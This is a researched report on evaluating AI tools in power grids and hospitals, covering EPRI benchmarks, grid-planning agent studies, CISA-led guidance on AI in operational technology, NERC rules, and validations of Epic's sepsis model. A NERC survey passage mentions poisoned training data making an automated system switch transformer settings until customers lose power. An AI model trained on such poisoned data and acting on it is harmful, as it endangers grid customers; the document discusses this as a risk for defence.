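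The test had three phases. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search. In the last phase, EPRI reworded some of the questions so that the models had to write their own short answers. EPRI ran each model three times and reported the median, because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. In the weighted scores, a hard question counted three times as much as an easy one.

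EPRI (2026) reported in a March summary that leading models answered 83 to 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when they had to write their own answers, and the top models scored only 46 to 71 per cent on expert-level questions. Web search added 2 to 4 per cent but sometimes brought in misleading material. The lower scores are more relevant to engineers at work, who do not have four options to choose from.

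E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 came first in EPRI's test and xAI's Grok 4 came last. Both companies have since released stronger models. EPRI now updates its results online as it tests new models, and a utility should use the updated results rather than the 2025 scores.

This is close to external evaluation, since EPRI did not build the models and does not sell them. But it measures a model's stored knowledge, while a product like Neutron also depends on retrieving the right page. EPRI plans to compare specialised tools with general models, which would be more useful to a plant deciding whether to buy one.

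### Agents on grid tasks

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps using other software, have made some serious mistakes in simulated grid work. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents on three planning tasks. One task was to examine the effects of particular equipment failures. The most dangerous failures leave the grid outside its limits however the power stations are adjusted, which can lead to a blackout.

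One of the four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not identify any of these failures and took the fewest steps to finish. Four agents are far too few to give a general failure rate, and all of them otherwise did the tasks well. But the study also found that agents put cost ahead of keeping the grid working simply because the prompt mentioned cost first, whereas a power engineer would know without being told that keeping the grid working matters more.

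*RestoreBench* (2026) tests seven models on repairing 46 cases in which power flow, the calculation operators use to work out the voltages and currents across a grid, fails to reach a solution. In the unsuccessful attempts, the calculation still failed, or the model proposed an invalid action, produced output in the wrong format or ran out of time. An operator would notice most of these problems, but could miss a dangerous failure left out of a planning report, because the report can still look finished.

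*PowerBench* (2026) tests agents on power-system data. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better search would not prevent every mistake. The models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled when they had to analyse several together.

Leaving the arithmetic to conventional software helps. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares language models working alone with agents that pass calculations to a solver, a program built for them. On larger grids, the models working alone got voltages wrong by about 10 per cent of the normal value, while operators typically try to keep voltages within about 5 per cent of it. Their schedules for charging electric cars left demand unmet and exceeded the site's power limit. The agents with a solver reported its numbers unchanged in every case tested. A buyer can ask a vendor which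 design it uses before running any tests.

### Why energy companies are buying

Neither PG&E nor CAISO was under an order like Hegseth's. PG&E was under time pressure at Diablo Canyon because state leaders decided in 2022 to keep the plant open until 2030, after the company had agreed to close it in 2025. PG&E then had to prepare a licence application of about 3,000 pages in what one of its vice presidents called "a very time-compressed manner". The tool came too late for that application, since the NRC's three-year review ended in April 2026, but PG&E bought it to help with the licensing requirements that followed.

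Staffing adds to the pressure. PG&E has warned that extending the plant's life a few years at a time makes it harder to keep qualified people, and the American Nuclear Society (2026) repeated this warning to state legislators in August. Experienced staff know where to look in 50 years of records, so a search tool is most attractive when they are leaving, but they are also the people most likely to spot a bad answer.

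Forecasts of rising electricity demand make every existing plant more valuable. California's energy commission expects the state's demand to grow by about half by 2045, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026). SAN's *What a California nuclear plant extension says about the future of energy* cites a forecast that US data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035, twice the record peak on California's grid. Some researchers doubt such numbers, partly because data-centre developers submit duplicate requests for power. These duplicates also lengthen connection queues, since planners may have to study projects that nobody will build. The studies include the kind of failure analysis that one of the four agents got wrong. Planners with the heaviest workloads have the most reason to buy an agent, but they may have little time to check its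 work.

Even under this pressure, both Californian operators began with paperwork and kept people in charge of decisions.

The published accounts of Neutron, NIVA and Genie do not report any power outage traced to an AI system. This is only modestly reassuring, because the tools are new and investigators could easily attribute an outage to human error if an engineer had acted on a bad AI summary.

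## Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems

PG&E and CAISO decided for themselves how far to use AI in their operations. On 3 December 2025, nine cyber security agencies from seven countries published advice for companies facing the same decision. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the 25-page guide, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in systems such as the controls for turbines, valves and breakers.

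The agencies classify uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Companies typically run language models on the office network and run predictive models near the equipment, using readings such as temperature and vibration to train them. By this measure, the document search at Diablo Canyon is an office tool, while a model that produces instructions for a control room on how to run a turbine is much closer to the equipment.

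The guide covers attacks in far more detail than accuracy, and its section on testing is three paragraphs long. This is unsurprising given who wrote it, since the companies named as contributors are BP and five sellers of network or security products.

### What the four principles ask of an operator

**Understand AI.** Before buying, the operator should learn how AI systems fail, check that the vendor designed the product securely, and agree on responsibilities with the vendor and any installer. It should then verify that the system works as intended before putting it into use. Once the system is in use, staff should check its output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, and keep up their manual skills. Manual skills matter for safety because staff who can no longer run the plant without the AI cannot reject its advice.

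Before choosing AI, the agencies advise, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job, then write down requirements and measures of success for testing and later use. The agencies give a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It should cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, using no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. The example says only that false alarms should be "rare", and it sets no limit on missed failures, which could wreck the generator. The one risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Later in the guide, the agencies tell operators to find out the rates of both false alarms and missed failures, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

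This principle also covers what to demand from vendors:

- a contract that spells out the product's AI features, with a list of its software components and where its models run
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- clear limits on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection
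- controls that let the operator switch AI features on and off

The last of these would have helped the cities that could not turn off AI in their office software. The list does not include error rates or test results. Elsewhere, the agencies suggest asking vendors about their testing and accept proof of a vendor's own security audits.

On **governance and assurance**, the agencies advise senior managers to commit to overseeing the system and to decide who is accountable for it before it arrives. Testing should start on dedicated test equipment and move on to more realistic set-ups, including "hardware in the loop", where real controllers run simulated machinery. The system should move to the live plant, for further tests, only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies acknowledge that AI standards mostly deal with office systems and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards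 of critical infrastructure. They do not define "sufficient", so each operator has to decide for itself what counts. Once the system is in use, the operator should keep checking its performance and set a threshold below which the plant goes back to running without AI.

The agencies advise operators to plan, before buying, how they would bypass or replace the AI if it fails. Operators should test changes to the model in simulation and log the live system's inputs and outputs. People should take part in critical decisions. The agencies urge particular caution where AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Any process that relies on AI must be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network, so that attackers cannot use the AI system as a way in.

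The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because they can produce plausible but false answers. The Industrial News headline *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* is stronger than the guidance supports. The agencies allow a language model to advise the person who decides, but if that person accepts every suggestion, the model is in effect making the decision.

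### Buying a model for gas turbines

Suppose a utility wants a predictive model to recommend settings for its gas turbines, such as how to divide the fuel between burners. A leaner flame generally produces less nitrogen oxide, a pollutant, but is more likely to pulsate or go out, and strong pulsations can damage the machine. The model suggests an adjustment every five minutes, and an operator accepts or rejects it. A separate protection system still shuts the turbine down if it reaches fixed limits.

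The agencies mostly leave open who should produce the evidence for such a purchase. One sensible division of the work would be:

| Evidence | Vendor | Utility (local evaluation) | External tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI features, software components, hosting, use of data | Supplies the details | Checks what the product sends out | – |
| Advantage over the existing way of tuning | – | Compares both on its own turbines | – |
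| How often, and when, recommendations are wrong | Reports its own tests | Tests with its own turbines' data | Checks the vendor's figures at several plants |
| Speed and fit with the plant's controllers | Lists the versions it tested | Tests on a rig | – |
| Resistance to attack and falsified sensor data | Supplies its security audits | Checks its own network | Tries to break in |
| Whether staff notice bad advice | – | Slips bad advice into simulator exercises | – |
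| Safe return to ordinary control | Provides the off switch | Switches the model off in a drill | – |
| Effect of a model update | Gives notice | Repeats the main tests | – |

The agencies do not ask for an external tester at any stage. The case for external testing is strongest for rare faults, such as a flame going out, because a tester with data from many plants could see whether the model tends to recommend settings that cause these faults.

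A model that recommends settings is also harder to test on old records than one that only predicts. A hospital can compare a warning with what later happened to the patient. But if the turbine model would have recommended a leaner flame and the operators didn't change the setting, the utility cannot tell from the records whether the flame would have gone out. A silent trial has the same weakness. The utility therefore needs a good simulator first, then a period of supervised use in which operators may follow the model only within a narrow range.

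The utility also has to consider how often the model gives advice. In an invented example, a model makes one recommendation every five minutes, or about 2,000 a week. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it makes about two harmful recommendations a week. If operators catch nine out of ten of those, one gets through about every five weeks. A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as 99.9 per cent safe. Whether the utility should accept the model depends on how reliably the protection system limits the damage.

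### Whether anyone has to follow it

The guide ends with a disclaimer that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. It had asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and a workshop was due in October. New York has audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

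A utility could make the advice binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract. These contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know whether any utility has done this.

Mandatory rules apply to much of the grid's cyber security. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them under a 2005 law. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact, depending on the risk to the grid if someone compromised them. According to FERC, large control centres are high impact.

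The CIP standards do not address AI specifically, but several can apply to an AI tool connected to a covered system. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes the main ones. CIP-002 requires a utility to identify and categorise its systems, CIP-004 covers who has access to them, CIP-007 covers patches and security monitoring, and CIP-010 covers configuration changes.

CIP-010 requires the utility to keep a baseline record of how each covered system is set up and to control any departures from it. But a vendor can update the turbine model, and so change the settings it recommends, without altering anything in that baseline. The utility's approval process may never detect the change. The international guide only partly closes this gap, because it tells operators to watch for changes in a model's behaviour but does not tell vendors to announce every update. The written terms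 of NSPM-11 give the US military stronger protection against unannounced changes.

The CIP standards protect the turbine model from intruders but do not require anyone to show, before the purchase, that its recommendations are right. The utility could face a penalty if bad advice led it to violate a reliability standard, even unintentionally. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether regulators would treat a decision driven by AI the same way as a human one.

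The standards also reserve their strictest rules for the medium- and high-impact categories, and NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found that most of the operational technology behind the grid now falls outside them. Our utility's turbines could easily be in the low-impact group, and a tool that only advises staff might not be covered by the standards at all.

FERC has nevertheless started to look at AI tools under the existing rules. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, FERC's staff report on the 2026 CIP audits raised the question of what access such tools have. Ampyx's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports that in some cases the tools could do more than the utilities' reviews had assessed. Ampyx is a consultancy that sells services to utilities, so it has a reason to present the findings as a warning.

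### NERC's own work on AI

NERC studied AI in real-time grid operations in a white paper, which the American Public Power Association has summarised. In its January roadmap, NERC considered whether AI required changes to the CIP standards. It recommended stronger login checks, encryption and faster work on cloud services, but did not recommend a standard for AI.

One reason may be that the industry did not rank AI as an urgent threat. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation for NERC, lists attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 risks in an industry survey. The ranking is weak evidence because the survey had only 88 responses, the scores were close together and 43 responses showed fatigue with the length of the list. The survey also asked only about sabotage, and its example was poisoned training data that makes an automated system switch transformer settings back and forth until some customers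 lose power. The list did not include a model giving bad advice without any attacker.

The roadmap does call for guidance on how to check vendors' security assurances. If NERC extended that guidance to accuracy claims, utilities could use it to judge the sort of evidence that vendors gave US cities.

Many AI products run on a vendor's cloud, which the CIP standards handle badly. NERC began a project to fix this in 2023. According to *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026) from WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, the drafters spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards before giving up. They then proposed a parallel set, the "100-series", which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as more flexible and better suited to outside suppliers. In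 the summer of 2026 NERC was still collecting informal comments.

NERC can move faster when FERC sets a deadline. In July 2026, FERC ordered it to file mandatory standards by the end of the year for data centres and similar users, whose demand can change almost instantly and destabilise the grid, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). It had a head start because it had set up a task force on the subject in 2024. These rules address AI's demand for power and do not cover AI that helps to run the grid.

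### Uptake and criticism

Industry bodies passed the international guide on quickly. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) alerted water utilities the day after its publication. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) recommended it for the systems that run hospital buildings, such as energy control and ventilation. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills presented it to the power industry on behalf of a company that operates plants. Operators have therefore had a chance to read the advice, but these sources do not show how many have tested a product differently or turned one down because of it.

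Operators themselves seem to have published little criticism. The security firm e2e-assure told Industrial News that attackers were already exploiting AI while operators' defences lagged behind official advice, but the firm sells such defences. If the firm is right, some operators are far from being able to follow the guide.

The guide arguably asks too much of small utilities. Few are likely to have spare turbine controllers to test on, and the industry ranked its shortage of cyber security staff ninth in NERC's survey, well above attacks on AI. Making the advice compulsory could also backfire. NERC lists regulation that lags behind technology as a risk. Its example is a utility that cancels a useful cloud security tool while it waits for guidance, then fails to notice intruders for more than 200 days.

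The guide is too lenient for a utility that does have the staff. Such a utility could follow every principle and still buy the turbine model without setting a maximum error rate or having anyone outside the company and its vendor test it.

EPRI, which ran the benchmark of power-sector questions, is trying to supply some of the missing detail. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a project called SAFERai.power, which will produce a list of ways AI can fail, templates in which vendors and utilities document the risks, and free assessment software. The project has more than 25 founding members, including PG&E, NERC, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft and Nvidia gain from AI sales, so the utilities will need to insist on the inconvenient numbers that many vendors left out of their GovAI FactSheets.

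## A sepsis warning model that hospitals adopted before outside testing

Power companies have published little about how often their AI tools are wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool for hospitals, is much better documented because university researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2021. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when the first of those tests was published.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Early treatment saves lives, and international guidelines strongly recommend that hospitals screen for sepsis. Hospitals therefore wanted an automatic alarm even though no official like Hegseth had ordered them to install one.

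Epic Systems released its sepsis warning model in 2018. The company's chief executive has said that its records software serves 54 per cent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Because the model comes with the records software, a hospital can turn it on without the separate purchase during which a buyer would normally ask for evidence.

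### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on its own data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

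Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. They identified which patients had developed sepsis, using public-health surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure, and checked whether the model had given a warning. Its AUC was 0.63.

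They also tested it at the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the resulting percentages. The last column gives the study's counts per 1,000 admissions.

| Measure | Meaning | Result | Per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags | 33% | 22 of 66 |
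| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent | 83% | 775 of 934 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 12% | 22 of 181 |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who do not have sepsis | 95% | 775 of 819 |

So for every 1,000 admissions the model caught 22 cases of sepsis, missed 44 and raised 159 false alarms. The negative predictive value is high largely because sepsis is uncommon. A nurse who assumed that no patient had it would be right 93 per cent of the time.

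Doctors had already spotted many of the 22 without the model. Only 183 patients flagged in the study had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about five per 1,000 admissions, and staff would have had to respond to 181 alarms to find them.

This was a local evaluation for Michigan, but much closer to an external one for every other hospital. The researchers described it as the first independent validation, and it came about three years after the model's release.

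### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said Michigan's threshold was fairly low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the 44 of 66 it missed at Michigan's threshold. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds.

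The definition of sepsis probably explains more of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when it began. If Epic counted any high score during the stay as a success, it would have included alarms that came too late to help.

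Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and that customers could read accuracy figures on a company website. Hospitals could therefore examine the model once they were customers, but researchers elsewhere could not. The Michigan team complained that "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" were accumulating for such products.

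### Further tests of the first version

In 2024 another Michigan team tested whether the model could recognise sepsis before doctors did. When the team excluded scores from after treatment had begun, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. The likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the score rises at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at noon. The model would appear to have given nearly two hours' warning, even though the score rose because the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

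Results also varied widely between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent, less than half Michigan's, and only 7.6 per cent of alarms were right. The model did worse in the hospitals that most need a good alarm. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that its performance was lower in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

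Sepsis alerts rose across 24 hospitals in early 2020, and nurses at Michigan described the number as untenable, according to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*. The model was the same, but the pandemic had changed the patients it was used on, so a test from 2019 would not have predicted the increase.

Some evidence favours the model. One hospital study, which identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 and 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe it as the only study to show a possible improvement in outcomes from Epic's model. They think bias is likely, because staff who look harder for sepsis also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate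 even if treatment doesn't improve.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, trained its copy on about 250,000 visits. Local training should help the model fit local conditions, but two hospitals using "version 2" may have different models. A published test from one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the other's model, even if the test was independent and well run.

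An independent multi-site study took more than three years to appear. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems after each system adopted the new version. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

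| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Visits with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. At three of the four sites, its AUC was at least as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alarms were false than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The alarm threshold also matters. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

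The 60 per cent figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases at Michigan and about 54 per cent at Emory.

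The table also makes the model look better than it would in practice, because it counts each hospital visit once and treats a warning as correct even if it came days before sepsis began. A nurse has to decide what an alarm means when it sounds. When the researchers assessed each 15-minute score separately, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours cut the number considerably but did not make the remaining alarms more accurate.

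The new alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look better than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and blood tests, the patient becomes more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers found no jump in recorded sepsis after the new alerts began, so the effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running a silent trial at Mass General Brigham before the hospital group decided whether to use the model. The trial covered 198,494 visits to nine hospitals between March and August 2024, and clinicians never saw the scores. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 20 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, at the top of the 14 to 20 per cent range that Epic had reported. Epic's figures for the second version have held up much better than those for the first, and local training is a plausible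 reason.

The trial also measured how the results changed with the definition of sepsis. It counted 5,832 visits with sepsis under the definition most common in research, which Epic used to train the model, but only 2,366 under the one used for US hospital quality reports. The AUC was 0.89 on the first definition, 0.94 on the second and 0.85 on a third that public-health officials use. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these three figures. When the researchers chose a threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis by the research definition, but only 6 or 7 per cent by the other two. A contract that guarantees a certain accuracy therefore has to specify the definition of sepsis.

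Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives.

### What hospitals did with the results

Hospitals were slow to abandon the first version after bad results. Researchers had found serious faults in it at Michigan in 2021 and again in 2024, but it was still triggering alerts there when the hospital switched to the new version in November 2024. Wong and colleagues explain that the four health systems could not test both versions silently because their clinical care depended on the alerts. A hospital in that position may reasonably prefer a poor alarm to none, but it is much less able to reject the product.

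In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first. Some may lack the staff to train a new model on their own records, though Epic's figures do not show why they have not switched.

### How many hospitals test their models

Surveys of local testing seem to give conflicting results. Paige Nong's national study, which found testing rates of 61 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, used 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals, 65 per cent of which had predictive models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief from ASTP (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), puts the 2024 rates at 82 and 74 per cent. Compared directly, these figures would suggest that testing rose in a year by 21 percentage points for accuracy and 30 for bias.

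Most of that difference comes from how the researchers counted. Both analyses used the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, in which hospitals report whether they have evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. The brief's headline figures include hospitals that evaluated only a few. Comparing each answer separately is fairer.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested it on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
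|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

Nong's figures of 61 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias are very close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested "all or most" of their models, so her team probably used that stricter count. By that count, testing rose by eight percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias, while the share of hospitals that tested any models barely changed.

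The adoption and testing rates also have different denominators. The 71 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 is a share of all hospitals that gave a usable answer, but the testing rates are shares of the users only. If 71 per cent of users tested all or most of their models for accuracy, then about half of all hospitals did so. The figures cover predictive models such as Epic's and exclude note-writing tools.

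Even the stricter count may overstate how much testing hospitals do. The survey question refers to data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can count a test that its parent organisation ran elsewhere. The survey does not record whether the test came before staff began using the model, or whether the model passed. The person answering is typically the chief information officer, and 15 per cent of respondents in 2024 did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy. Only about half of the hospitals responded, though the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents.

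Independent hospitals are the least likely to test their predictive AI for accuracy. In 2024, 41 per cent of those using it had done so, compared with 76 per cent of hospitals that belong to a larger system. The rate was 53 per cent for government-owned hospitals and 60 per cent for rural ones. It was 80 per cent among customers of the largest records vendor (presumably Epic, though the brief does not name it) and 52 per cent among customers of its competitors. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate rose in most groups but fell slightly among independent hospitals. These breakdowns appear to use the "all or most" count.

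Money and staff explain some of this, as Nong's team found. Small hospitals also have too few patients for a good test, however skilled their staff. The Mass General Brigham trial included two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly remote sites with fewer than 25 beds. Together they had 19 sepsis cases in five and a half months by the quality-reporting definition, or about ten each. If the model catches six out of ten cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 26 to 88 per cent. Such a hospital would have to pool its records with others or rely on someone else's test.

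In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, called for outside validation of such models before widespread use. They also wanted health systems to fund data scientists who could test the models locally, and worried that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to check. The tests of version 2 show that large academic centres can check a model, but they are little evidence that an independent rural hospital could.

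### Why no regulator had to examine it first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In December 2016 Congress removed certain "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the law. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

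1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

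The fourth condition is the hardest for a sepsis alarm to meet. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. A sepsis model that gives a few hours' warning looks much more like the 24-hour version. CITI Program, a training organisation, also lists sepsis alerts among the functions that the FDA treats as devices.

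So the FDA probably could examine a model like Epic's, but nothing required it to do so before hospitals started using the model. In 2018 the agency had published only a draft of its guidance. The final version came in September 2022, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the first model and Epic was about to release the second. The guidance is also not binding. A vendor decides for itself whether its product is a device, and if it decides that it isn't, the FDA would intervene only if it noticed and disagreed.

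The line depends on what the vendor intends the software to do, which is open to dispute. Epic describes its score as a probability that helps clinicians identify hard-to-spot cases. A vendor could say that such a score only adds patients to a watch list for doctors to consider. How the first condition applies is also uncertain. Repeated measurements of a signal count as a pattern, but a single routine blood pressure reading generally does not, and a patient on a ward may have readings every few hours. Neither of the 2026 validation studies mentions any FDA review of Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues do cite research on a different sepsis tool that the agency had authorised, so a vendor can evidently get a sepsis product through the process.

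FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation, because most of the earlier policy remains. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third condition. Such software still fails the fourth, so the change probably makes little difference to a sepsis alarm.

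The FDA recommends that software outside the device definition come with a plain-language description of its data and validation results, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. From such a label, a doctor at Michigan in 2019 could have learned that Epic's figures came from three other health systems and were based on billing codes. But the vendor would have written the label, and nobody at the FDA would have had to check it, because the agency does not oversee software outside the definition as a device.

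## AI note-taking and chat tools in public health systems

Public health systems use two kinds of generative AI tool to write text. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, while a general chat tool drafts or summarises whatever staff paste into it. Public bodies in Ontario, the United States and England have all encouraged staff to use one or the other. The text these tools produce is harder to check than a sepsis score, which researchers can compare with what later happened to the patient. To check the text, someone has to know what it should have said.

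### From the conversation to the signed note

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes what scribes do. They typically work in four steps:

1. A phone or computer records the doctor, the patient and anyone else in the room.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and may label who said what.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. It may also draft letters and suggest clinical codes.
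4. The clinician corrects and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's record.

Suppose a woman brings her father to a clinic. He says his tablets make him dizzy, and she mentions that she takes an antidepressant. In step 2 the software may transcribe the name of his tablets wrongly, especially if he has a strong accent or a speech disorder. It may also attribute the daughter's words to her father, so that his note lists a drug he has never taken. In step 3 the model may leave out the dizziness or add a normal heart examination that nobody carried out. If the scribe is not connected to the records system, the doctor has to copy and paste the note in step 4 and may put it in another patient's file.

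### The case for moving quickly

Ontario's doctors have long asked for help with paperwork, CJME reported. NHS England says AI scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*, or up to 50 to 75 minutes a day for a doctor with 25 consultations. NHS England also reports that emergency departments saw 13.4 per cent more patients per shift. Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech* mentions a London-wide study that found "transformative benefits" for patients and clinicians.

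Chat tools may save a similar amount of time. VA GPT, a tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) built for its staff, had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025 and saved each of them an estimated two to three hours a week, according to Task & Purpose. If that is right, the total is about 200,000 to 300,000 hours a week, the work of at least 5,000 full-time staff.

If a scribe saves even two minutes per consultation, a practice with ten doctors that tests it for three months before using it gives up about 500 hours of their time. In a health service with long waiting lists, some patients would be seen later as a result.

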